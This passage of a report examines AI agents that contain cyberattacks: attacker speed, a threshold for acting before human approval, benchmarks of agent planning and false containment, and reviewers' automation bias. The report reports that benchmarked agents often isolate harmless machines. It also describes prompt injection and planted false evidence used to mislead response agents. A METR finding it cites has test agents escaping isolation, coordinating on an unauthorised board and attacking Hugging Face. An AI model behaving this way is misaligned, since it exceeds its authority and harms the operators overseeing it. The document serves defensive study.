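The 22-second median hand-off is probably the least relevant of these figures to approval. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, for example through malicious advertisements, and pass their access to a second group that may deploy ransomware. In 2022 the median hand-off took more than eight hours. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. The second group can then start whenever it likes, so damage doesn't necessarily begin after 22 seconds. But an alert about ordinary malware may already involve a ransomware gang,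 and Mandiant advises treating such alerts as high priority, which lengthens the queue if an analyst has to approve every containment.

CrowdStrike's figure is closer to what an approver needs. It measures "breakout time", how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another in the same organisation. The average was 29 minutes for criminals, excluding government spies. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. A few slow intrusions can raise the average, so the median may well be shorter.

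The data come from CrowdStrike's software and threat hunters. An intruder who never reaches a second machine has no breakout time, so the average omits attacks that defenders stopped on the first machine. The company's earliest comparison of attacker groups, described in *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report*, was even narrower because it counted only intrusions in which CrowdStrike had detected movement between machines and could attribute the attack. At that time, CrowdStrike said defenders had roughly two hours to detect, investigate and contain an intrusion.

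Record cases are even less representative. A CrowdStrike press release (2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access. Another, from August (CrowdStrike, 2026), describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. These cases show only that such speed is possible. The shortest recorded time can also only fall as a company observes more attacks. CrowdStrike's August report is the first to count automated attacks as well as hands-on intrusions (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink*, 2026), so its sample isn't comparable with earlier ones.

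Palo Alto Networks provides the fullest picture because it gives both a median of two days and a figure for the fastest quarter of intrusions, 72 minutes or less. Its announcement, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), leaves out the median and attributes the 72 minutes to "the fastest cases", so a reader could easily mistake that figure for a record.

The announcement also says these attacks were four times faster than the year before, when the fastest quarter took up to 285 minutes. That is correct, but a change in a small share of cases was enough to produce this result. In 2024, 19% of the incidents reached data theft in under an hour, and 25% within 285 minutes. In 2025, 22% did so in under an hour, and 25% within 72 minutes. If all these percentages refer to the same kind of cases, the share of attacks that took 72 minutes or less rose by at most six percentage points.

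The sample covers more than 750 cases that Unit 42 handled between October 2024 and September 2025, about 65% of them at organisations headquartered in the US. The PDF edition, Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), adds that every case had escalated until the SOC called for backup. The sample therefore excludes attacks that a SOC contained by itself, and fast attacks were presumably harder to contain. Unit 42 also emphasised cases that reveal new trends. Its figures therefore probably overstate the share of attacks seen by an ordinary SOC that would reach data theft within an hour.

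The companies disagree about why attackers have become faster. Palo Alto Networks credits AI, and Unit 42 had earlier simulated an AI-assisted attack that reached data theft in 25 minutes. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and it still blames most breaches on human and systemic failures. If Palo Alto Networks is right, the time available for approval will probably keep shrinking as AI tools improve.

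Many victims wouldn't have gained anything from faster approval, or from an agent with full authority to contain attacks, because nobody had noticed the attack. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the organisation learned of the attack from the attackers. Espionage intrusions took a median of 122 days to discover.

### How long approval takes

There are far fewer measurements of how long human approval takes than of how fast attackers move. Palo Alto Networks, which sells automated response tools, blames slow containment on unclear ownership and manual validation. It recommends giving automated tools explicit authority to act, but doesn't report how long the manual steps take. The port exercises by Mohsin and colleagues timed only the whole response, most of which may have been investigation rather than waiting for approval.

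A company can easily measure its own approval times from the agent's activity log. Nights and weekends need a separate count, because an average drawn mostly from weekday afternoons would understate the delay at midnight on a Friday. The crisis cell will rarely handle enough real incidents to measure its approval times this way, so an unannounced telephone drill is a better test.

At the invented manufacturer, the analyst took two minutes to approve the first isolation, and the crisis cell needed 40 minutes to assemble. By CrowdStrike's average, an attacker reaches a second machine 29 minutes after first access. If the alert comes 15 minutes after first access and the agent investigates for three, 11 minutes remain, which is enough time for the analyst to approve but not for the cell to assemble. Compared with Palo Alto Networks' median of two days to data theft, however, 40 minutes is a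 short delay. The company therefore can't decide whether an agent should wait from attack speeds alone. It also has to estimate what the attacker would do to a particular system in the meantime, and how much harm a wrong action would do.

### Acting first or asking first

The following rule is an original illustration, not an industry standard, and all its figures are invented. It uses four quantities:

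- p is the probability that the attack is real.
- C is the cost of a wrong action, such as disconnecting a healthy server.
- D is the damage an attacker does while approval is pending.
- r is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops.

If the agent acts first, it causes a needless loss only when there was no attack, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it asks first, the company suffers the damage D whenever the attack is real. It also pays for the wrong actions that the reviewer lets through. The expected cost of asking is therefore

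pD + (1 − p)(1 − r)C

A correct disconnection also stops the assembly lines, but the company pays for that whether the agent acts or asks, so it drops out of the comparison. Acting first is cheaper when

(1 − p)C < pD + (1 − p)(1 − r)C

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves (1 − p)rC < pD, and solving for p gives

p > rC / (rC + D)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability above which the agent should act without asking. With r = 0.8 and amounts in euros, the manufacturer's thresholds would be as follows.

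| Action | C | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | 500 | 20,000 | about 2% |
| Disconnect the production-planning server | 400,000 | 100,000 | about 76% |
| Disconnect the server, with faster approval | 400,000 | 13,000 | about 96% |
| Block only the purchasing department's route to the server | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 7% |

Suppose the agent estimates a 60% chance that the 23:52 login is the attacker's. Disconnecting the server immediately has an expected cost of 160,000 euros, compared with 92,000 for requesting approval, so the agent should request approval. At 90%, the expected cost is 40,000 euros for disconnecting and 98,000 for requesting approval, so it should disconnect the server. Supporters of human approval and supporters of autonomous containment could both accept this result, because they would be talking about different probabilities.

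The third row shows that faster approval can reduce the damage from delay without giving the agent more autonomy. If damage builds up evenly over the 40 minutes, cutting D from 100,000 to 13,000 requires an answer in about five minutes. A company could achieve this by putting one director on call with authority over the server, instead of assembling the whole cell. The agent should then ask even when it is 90% sure. The low threshold in the fourth row holds only if the block stops the attacker as effectively as a full disconnection would.

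D is the hardest number to estimate. It has to be an average over all the attackers the company might face, not the median or the record case. Suppose one attacker in ten would wreck the server within 40 minutes, at a cost of 1,000,000 euros, and the other nine wouldn't touch it in that time. D is then 100,000 euros. A manager who plans for the record case, as vendors' headlines encourage, would set D at 1,000,000 euros, and the threshold would drop to 24%. One who plans for the median attacker would set D near zero and never let the agent act first.

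The threshold is less sensitive to r. With the original D of 100,000, a reviewer who stops half the wrong disconnections gives a threshold of 67%, and one who stops all of them gives 80%. If the reviewer approves everything, r is zero and so is the threshold, because asking adds only delay. Even then, a 1% suspicion doesn't justify disconnecting the server, because acting would have an expected cost of 396,000 euros. The rule leaves out the option of doing nothing and continuing to investigate, so it applies only once there is enough evidence to make the action worth proposing.

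### Where the rule can mislead

The rule assumes that the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the logins it rates at 90% are attacks. If only six in ten are, the agent will disconnect the server when it should have asked, losing an average of 68,000 euros each time. Agents have to be tested to find out whether they can estimate probabilities this well, since a probability displayed in a vendor's console isn't evidence that they can.

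It also assumes that reviewers approve every correct action. In practice a tired director might refuse to stop the factory during a real attack. Let a be the share of correct requests that reviewers refuse, and L the extra loss when they do. Asking then costs a further paL, and the threshold becomes

rC / (rC + D + aL)

If directors refuse 5% of correct requests and each refusal costs 2 million euros, the threshold for acting on the server without approval falls from 76% to about 62%. A company that counts only the mistakes its reviewers prevent will therefore set the threshold too high.

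The remaining assumption, that errors are independent, is the most dangerous one to get wrong. With a threshold of 2%, the agent may isolate as many as 49 healthy workstations for every infected one. That is tolerable if the mistakes happen one at a time over several years, since each costs only 500 euros. But suppose the agent mistakes a routine software update for ransomware and isolates all 800 workstations in one morning. The bill would be 400,000 euros at 500 euros each, but the true cost would be far higher because the help desk couldn't keep up and nobody could borrow a colleague's computer. If the total were 4 million euros, each isolation would have cost 5,000 euros, and the workstation threshold should have been about 17%.

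A large number of alerts can also make a false alarm look more convincing than it is. If 800 machines run the same update and trigger the same detection, their alerts amount to roughly one piece of evidence, not 800. A reviewer might notice that the requests all started with the update and refuse them together, so the figure for r could understate how useful a reviewer is during a burst.

### When security software causes the outage

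McAfee's faulty update of April 2010 made its antivirus software act on the same false positive on every affected machine. A wrong quarantine is normally easy to reverse, but many of these machines lost the network connection that administrators would have used to reverse it, so technicians had to repair them one by one in person.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to the files its endpoint software uses to recognise new attacks. The software tried to read a value that wasn't there and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

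The 2024 outage is evidence of what happens when identical copies of trusted software receive the same bad input. It wasn't false containment, since the software hadn't judged those computers to be under attack. Pressure for speed also contributed. CrowdStrike distributed this type of file quickly so that customers could detect new threats, and it sent the faulty one without first trying it on a small group of customers. Some customers had set their software to stay one version behind to avoid faulty releases, but that setting didn't cover this type of file.

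CrowdStrike has since released these files in stages, and an agent can contain attacks in stages too. It could isolate the first few workstations immediately, check whether a program on them is encrypting files, and continue only if one is. The check should use different evidence from the original alert, such as the contents of a renamed file, because running the same detection again would repeat any mistake.

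## How well agents choose a response, and how attackers can mislead them

An agent that contains attacks without approval has to choose a suitable action and apply it to the right machine. It also has to recognise when its evidence is too weak, because a threshold for acting without approval depends on the agent accurately estimating how likely the attack is to be real. Researchers have mostly tested the choice of action, usually by giving the agent a network known to have been attacked and measuring whether it can plan the repair.

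### Why repair plans fail

*IRCopilot* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 12 compromised practice machines, divided into 130 sub-tasks. A person carried out whatever the model recommended, without adding any judgement. OpenAI's o1 did best, completing 87% of the sub-tasks but only five of the 12 machines, because a machine counted only if every sub-task on it succeeded. GPT-4 completed 58% of the sub-tasks and one machine.

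The five models failed 174 sub-tasks in total. In 74 cases the model chose the wrong strategy, and in 30 it wrote a wrong command. The rest came from overlooked details, bad guidance, misread results and forgotten findings. Checking commands before running them would therefore have prevented only a minority of the failures.

Lin and colleagues then built IRCopilot, which splits the work among four sessions of a model. One plans and keeps a tree of open and finished tasks, one writes commands, one interprets their output, and one looks for mistakes in what the other three produce. IRCopilot completed 1.5 times as many sub-tasks as GPT-4 alone, but only 1.14 times as many as o1 alone, which had left little room for improvement. (Vinay's survey gives the first figure as up to 150% more, which is impossible, since GPT-4 had already completed over half of the sub-tasks.)

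Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models read-only copies of the disks of ten compromised cloud servers, plus alerts and scan results from a security product. Each model had to report what had happened and write a repair plan, and three other AI models graded the work against 280 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 72.4% across detection and planning. No model found every problem and planned every repair on even one server.

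All 23 models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was almost 35 percentage points. They tended to propose the obvious first fix and omit the rest. They also did worse on persistence mechanisms, which are hidden ways for an attacker to get back in, detecting 59% on average. If the manufacturer's agent cleaned the six workstations but missed such a mechanism, the company might reopen the factory while the attacker still had a way in.

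### Comparing actions before taking one

A model that settles on the first plausible action can miss a better one. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, February 2026) addresses this with an agent that compares several actions before choosing. The agent uses a small language model, fine-tuned on 50,000 examples of incidents and recoveries, to propose actions and predict their results.

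The agent starts by reading the logs and estimating which of six stages are complete: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, hardening the system and restoring services. It then proposes three possible next actions. For each one it simulates three ways in which the rest of the recovery might go, continuing until all six stages are complete. An action's score is the average cost of those three imagined recoveries,

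score(a) = (T₁ + T₂ + T₃) / 3

and the agent takes the action with the lowest score. Afterwards it compares the alerts it predicted with those that actually arrive. If they differ too much, GPT-5.2, a larger model, suggests another explanation of the attack, and the agent plans again.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent is choosing between two actions and imagines three recoveries for each (the numbers here are invented). If it first disables the stolen administrator account, the recoveries take five, six and seven steps, an average of six. If it first restores the purchasing workstations, the recoveries take eight, nine and ten steps, an average of nine, because the attacker still has the account and encrypts the machines again. The agent therefore disables the account first. It also rejects vague actions such as "review security settings" by this comparison, because they complete none of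 the six stages and so make every imagined recovery longer.

However, the same model proposes the actions and predicts their consequences, so if it wrongly treats disabling the account as harmless, all three simulations will probably repeat the mistake.

Gao and colleagues tested the February agent on logs from four public collections of past incidents. It recovered up to 23% faster than DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They measured recovery time in steps rather than minutes. Each action counted as one unit, an action that GPT-5.2 judged superfluous counted as two, and a plan that never reached full recovery counted as 20. All the systems had similar failure rates, so the agent seems to have wasted fewer steps without being more reliable than the others.

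It was also slow, taking about 20 minutes to plan five actions on a single high-end graphics processor. The computation grows with the number of candidates multiplied by the number of simulations for each, so a larger search would take longer.

The agent's alert predictions were worst during normal activity, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common attack patterns. Gao and colleagues explain that false alarms follow no pattern. This is a problem for using such an agent to contain attacks, because the manufacturer's agent needs a good idea of what normal activity looks like to decide whether the 23:52 login is only the nightly backup.

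### Rehearsing the plan in a digital twin

A digital twin is a working copy of a network in which an agent can try out commands without touching the original. Two systems from August 2026 use one to check outcomes that the February agent could only predict. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes a test with five servers. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a test on a network resembling a company's, with about 33 components.

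The larger system first infers which techniques the attacker used and against which machines. It then checks this explanation by replaying the attack in the twin and comparing the resulting alerts with the real ones. If they don't match, it revises the explanation once. In one scenario, the system identified how the attacker had gained administrator rights in 15% of runs before the revision and 65% after it. The gain was smaller in the simplest scenario, where the average share of runs that identified each of the attacker's techniques rose from 50% to 60%.

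Next, the system simulates different orders of repair and picks the machine to recover first. For that machine, it generates two candidate actions and two possible continuations of each. Another model translates every action into commands and adds commands to verify the result. The system first checks that the files, services and connections named in the commands exist. It then runs the commands in the twin to see whether they have the intended effect, and resets the twin before trying the next candidate. If any command fails, even late in one continuation, the system rejects the candidate. If it rejects every candidate, it takes no action and the trial counts as a failure.

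A rough calculation shows why this helps so much. In the smaller study, Gao and colleagues had Codex, an AI coding agent, compare 150 of their model's proposed actions with actions known to be correct. About 85% advanced the recovery as far as the correct ones did. If mistakes were independent, six actions, one for each stage, would all be good only about 39% of the time (0.853⁶). If the model instead proposed two actions at each stage and the twin rejected every bad one, a stage would fail only when both proposals were bad, about 2.2% of the time (0.147²). All six stages would then succeed about 88% of the time.

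Both August systems recovered the network in roughly 90% of trials. This agreement with the calculation is probably partly luck, because one model makes both proposals and will often get both wrong, and a recovery usually covers several machines. Still, the calculation shows how a model with mediocre proposals can produce fairly reliable plans if something else catches its mistakes.

The 33-component test used three attacks, with attackers ranging from "novice" to "expert". The baselines were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and the table compares the twin-based system with whichever baseline recovered the network most often.

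| Attacker | Recovery rate | Planning time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90%, against 72% for GPT-5.5 | 80 minutes, against 29 | 44 seconds, against 67 |
| Experienced | 88%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.8 | 103 minutes, against 74 | 138 seconds, against 152 |
| Expert | 86%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.8 | 107 minutes, against 80 | 144 seconds, against 145 |

The paper's main reported advantage is 18 to 31 percentage points, but the 31-point figure is from a comparison with the weakest baseline. The system's advantage over the strongest baseline is at most 26 points.

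The five-server test gives better evidence that the checking itself matters. Across 50 runs per attack, the twin-based system recovered the network about 90% of the time, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each did so less than 75% of the time. IRCopilot and another research system, LLM-IR, recovered it 50% to 65% of the time. LLM-IR also compares simulated recoveries but has no twin in which to try the commands. Gao and colleagues report that the twin-based system's recovery time was 15% shorter than that of the four general models, but this excludes time spent planning and checking in the twin.

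That omitted time matters because planning took 80 to 107 minutes in the larger test, while carrying out the plan took less than two and a half. CrowdStrike reports that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, so twin-checked planning is currently of little use for deciding whether to isolate the first workstation. It suits recovery, when someone has already stopped the spread and an extra hour of planning does little harm compared with restoring a factory's systems in the wrong order.

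The recovery rates are probably higher than a real company would see. In the larger test, the system rehearsed its commands in the twin, and a trial succeeded if they worked in that same twin. A company would need a perfect copy of its network to have the same advantage, but real copies lag behind. If someone changed the production-planning server's configuration on Friday afternoon and the twin dates from Thursday, a command could pass the rehearsal and fail on the server. Neither study measured how much of the gain remains when the twin and the network differ.

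### What a rehearsal can't catch

The twin shows whether a command does what the agent intended, but not whether the agent should have intended it. A command that isolates a healthy server will pass every check, because the server does leave the network. The planning tests also begin with a real attack, so they don't measure how often an agent would respond when there was no attack.

Business consequences are mostly missing too. Both August systems measure a response by the time it takes. The five-server planner gives some machines more weight in choosing what to recover first, while the 33-component planner treats all machines alike, but neither counts the production lost when an agent disconnects something. By their measure, disconnecting the production-planning server would look minor because it takes a few seconds.

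Other researchers have started to deal with this. *AgentSOC* (2026), a proof of concept, includes business impact when it ranks ways of containing an attack. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that uses a simplified twin to check whether a containment measure would make other systems fail. The system also prepares a script for undoing each action, and must refer a decision to a person when it is very uncertain. These features are sensible, but somebody has to supply facts that a copy of the network would not show, such as that the manufacturer's plant can run on printed orders for four hours.

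The tests also give agents more evidence than they might have in a real attack. In both August studies the sensors kept working, whereas a real attacker may switch them off or delete the logs. Wang and colleagues came closer to reality by including attacks whose traces had been partly erased, and found that models struggled to look for intrusions that hadn't triggered an alert. How an agent behaves when an entire log source stops reporting is a separate and important question, because missing logs can look like an absence of attacks.

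Attackers who adapt are even harder to model. The larger twin system's planning model assumes that a machine that is safe now will stay safe throughout the recovery, which is a strong assumption when planning alone takes more than an hour. The smaller system simulates an attack spreading from machine to machine, but the attacks in its tests followed prepared scenarios. A real intruder who noticed that the company had disabled the administrator account might switch to another, or start encrypting everything at once.

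### Do agents act too readily?

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measures false containment directly, using a simulation in which an agent can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset user accounts. An attacker, also a language model, sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to steal it, unless the agent intervenes. Each run lasts at most 15 steps. The containment score depends on the actions the agent takes, not on what it writes in its report.

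Four models from late 2025 each had 40 runs. Barnes reports the results as percentages of all runs, and the table below converts them into numbers of runs. The fourth column adds the share of runs with a mistake, counting only runs in which the model acted.

| Model | Runs in which it contained something | Runs with at least one wrong containment | Share of acting runs with a mistake | Average step of first containment |
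|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |

When they acted, all four models correctly identified the real threat, but they often contained something harmless as well, taking about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. Depending on the model, agents had looked at trustworthy evidence about the particular machine, domain or account before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions.

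Barnes calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 partially calibrated because it waited longer and made mistakes in 45% of all runs, against 82.5% for GPT-5.2. But in the runs where it acted, it was about as likely to make a mistake as DeepSeek 3.2, as the fourth column shows. Much of its advantage came from doing nothing in 15 runs. Every run contained an attack, so in those 15 it left an attack unanswered, which the error rate does not count.

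The total score leaves that price out too. A correct containment earns one point, a wrong one loses half a point, and a missed attack costs nothing. Ignoring a small charge for each step, acting raises the expected score when

p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0

which means whenever the probability p that the target is right exceeds one third. That could be a reasonable rule for isolating a laptop, but it would be reckless for the manufacturer's production-planning server, for which the threshold worked out in the previous section was about 76%. Wrong actions also stop costing points once they reach a cap. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest total score of the four despite making mistakes in 26 of its 40 runs, and Barnes warns against using the total to decide whether an agent is ready for deployment.

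The error rates are only a rough guide. With 40 runs per model, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The models may have used the containment tools more because the instructions listed every tool with examples of its use, and because they had a 15-step deadline. Newer models may also be more restrained. But the experiment is fairly good evidence that a model can understand an attack and still contain too much, which a benchmark that tests only whether the model identifies the culprit would miss.

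Training may not easily fix this. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a small model in the simulation, rewarding correct containment and penalising mistakes. The trained model still made a wrong containment in 70% of its runs.

OpenSec uses "calibration" to mean restraint, or acting only when there is enough evidence. An agent needs accurate probabilities to apply the threshold for acting without approval, but OpenSec can't test their accuracy because it doesn't collect any. In one scenario from the five-server study, the attacker had compromised three servers, and the model correctly rated each of them as almost certainly compromised. But it also gave each of the other two a 42% chance of being compromised. For the manufacturer, 42% would be far above the threshold of about 2% for isolating a workstation and well below the one for disconnecting the production-planning server. The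 study's three scenarios are too few to show whether such a 42% is about right in general.

### Reading what the attacker wrote

An agent in incident response can't avoid material from the attacker, because it has to open the suspicious email, examine the malicious file and read the logs of machines that the attacker controls. In the invented Friday night scenario, it would read six ransom notes that the attackers wrote.

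Prompt injection hides instructions in data that the AI reads, to make it act against its owner. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to a failure to separate commands from content, which they call instruction boundary collapse. Conventional software can keep the two in different places, but a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of an email as text, and has to work out which is which. It usually succeeds, but it can fail because the distinction depends on interpretation. Xu and colleagues add that an agent's memory and its many steps can turn one small compromise into the failure of a whole investigation.

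Barnes placed such text in every OpenSec scenario and counted a failure when an agent's action used a detail, such as a machine name, that appeared only in the planted text. Crude attempts to override the models' instructions succeeded in at most 7% of runs. Text that fitted the situation and used the language of security work succeeded in 15% to 25%. Longer or multilingual attempts succeeded in at most 10%, so plausibility seems to have mattered more than complexity. Waiting before acting doesn't protect an agent if it spends the extra time reading the attacker's text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited longest and still failed against the plausible text in 20% of runs.

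Attackers can also mislead an agent with false evidence that contains no instructions. They may plant records that make a healthy machine look infected, or an infected one look healthy. A filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch these false records, because they read like ordinary accounts of what happened. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers misled AI-run IT operations by manipulating the monitoring data.

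People fall for false evidence too, but deceiving an agent can lead directly to an action. An attacker who can't reach the production-planning server could still stop the factory by convincing the agent that the server is infected, so that the agent isolates it. Barnes expects attackers to try to provoke false containment in this way. An attacker might also practise beforehand on the same model the defender uses, which isn't possible with a particular analyst.

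Better probability estimates don't stop attackers from misleading an agent, because attackers can manipulate the evidence behind those estimates. An agent may be right in nine out of ten ordinary cases where it is 90% confident, yet wrong in nearly all the cases an attacker has set up to look the same. Its past performance is therefore a less reliable guide to how it will handle a deceptive attacker than to how it will handle an ordinary false alarm.

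A company can make its agent harder to deceive by requiring evidence from sources that an attacker is unlikely to control at the same time. OpenSec marks each source as untrusted, corroborated or verified, and a real system could use similar labels. The manufacturer's agent might treat a log entry from a compromised workstation as a reason to investigate, but require confirmation from the backup software's records, or from a person, before acting on the server. Confirmation takes time and fails if the attacker also controls the second source, but it should stop many attempts that rely on a single email or file.

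### Limits for an agent that has been deceived

Since these defences can fail, a company also has to limit what a deceived agent can do. Researchers seem to have neglected this. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a survey of 100 papers published between January 2023 and March 2026, concludes that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet limited their authority or made their behaviour auditable.

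The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, written with agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, is most useful here because its limits on permissions and credentials work even if the model misunderstands what it reads. If the manufacturer's investigating agent has no permission to disconnect the server, no text in a ransom note can make it do so. Under the guidance, agents also cannot write to their logs, so investigators can later find out what a deceived agent had read.

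Prompt injection also strengthens the case for the guidance's rule that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If an agent decides when a case is serious enough to ask for approval, an attacker can try to persuade it not to ask.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* proposes limiting a response agent to requesting actions from a closed list. According to the paper, NIST already limits automated containment in industrial control systems to actions that operators have vetted. That rule would suit the manufacturer's factory systems, where an improvised command could do physical damage. If deleting backups isn't on the list, hidden instructions can't make the agent do it. Isolating a workstation would be on the list, though, so a deceived agent could still isolate the wrong one. The company would also need a cap on the number of isolations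 and separate permissions for each class of action.

Agents can exceed their scope even when nobody is deceiving them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

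These agents had a task that involved hacking, so the incident can't show how often a defensive agent would leave its own network. But it shows that a network meant to be isolated may not be, and that agents can combine their efforts in ways their operators didn't plan. The software that enforces a cap on isolations therefore has to count all the agents' actions together and run somewhere none of them can change.

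## Whether human approval catches an agent's mistakes

An approval gate protects a company only if the reviewer refuses bad requests. A company whose analysts use a generative assistant also depends on them to notice when its advice is wrong. The formula for deciding whether to act first or ask first used an invented value of 80% for r, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops. Real values are hard to find, but researchers have measured how people check machines for decades, and a few recent experiments have tested security analysts as reviewers.

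### How reviewers come to miss mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias can produce errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

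In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that watched the gauges and recommended actions. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97% of them. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

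Reviewers can also lose situational awareness, their grasp of what is happening and why. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people plan routes with software that made varying amounts of the decisions, and then the software failed. People who had relied on it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide by themselves. The researchers attributed this mainly to the change from working on a problem to watching software do it. An analyst who has spent the evening approving an agent's requests may also understand too little to judge an unusual one.

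Loss of skill takes longer. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an analysis of industrial control rooms rather than an experiment, pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that gives operators practice and leaves them the rare, difficult cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this to AI agents and argues that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Much of its evidence about agents is early or comes from users' own accounts, so any estimate of how quickly SOC analysts would lose their skills is still a guess.

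Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the agent's actions went through automatically, typically because the user preferred a mode that approves everything to answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often review works.

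### What analysts did with wrong advice

The most useful experiment comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent it tested. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without AI, and another of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short justification. (A third group received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know it.)

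The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. For example, Bono might pair a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365 with the justification the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and agreed | Analysts without AI who reached the same verdict |
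|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences for "harmless" verdicts were statistically significant. A wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss an attack. Analysts had good reason to trust these verdicts, since Bono had accurately told them that 95% were correct. Analysts who saw the verdicts correctly classified about 17 of the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, on average, compared with 13 for analysts without AI. But the mistakes that the verdicts caused were missed attacks, which usually do far more harm than false alarms.

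Analysts with the agent took about 50 minutes for the queue and those without it about 57, a difference that could be chance. (The paper labels these figures as seconds per email, but they add up only as minutes for the whole queue.)

Bono concludes that analysts don't automatically accept "malicious" verdicts. That seems right, but they rejected only 46% of the wrong ones, which isn't very reassuring about containment, because a request to isolate a workstation is much like a "malicious" verdict. The AI explains little of this, since analysts without it misjudged the same emails almost as often. If r were 46% instead of 80%, the manufacturer's threshold for disconnecting its server without asking would fall from 76% to about 65%.

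Bono also recommends that people stop reviewing emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. This would save a lot of time, but analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had mislabelled, and the company would miss those without the review. Approval gates leave a similar gap because they cover only actions the agent proposes, and the AI misled analysts most when it reported that nothing was wrong.

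Other trials report large gains without showing what happens when the AI is wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested 162 administrators who manage access to company systems and found that an agent raised their accuracy by 48% and cut their time by 43%. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of analysts using a product from the vendor Dropzone AI, claims 22–29% higher accuracy. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives results by scenario that imply smaller gains. Accuracy was 97% with the product and 86% without it in one scenario, a relative gain of 13%, and 85% with it and 81% without it in the other, a relative gain of 5%. Investigations were 45% and 61% faster, respectively.

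*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 people who weren't security analysts, with an assistant built on older models. Each person judged either emails or network traffic, both with and without the assistant, in varying order. Those judging traffic found 75% of the intrusions with the assistant and 59% without it. Across both tasks, people corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times, ignored good advice 14 times and changed a right answer to a wrong one 8 times. In the email task, confident wording made people more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct.

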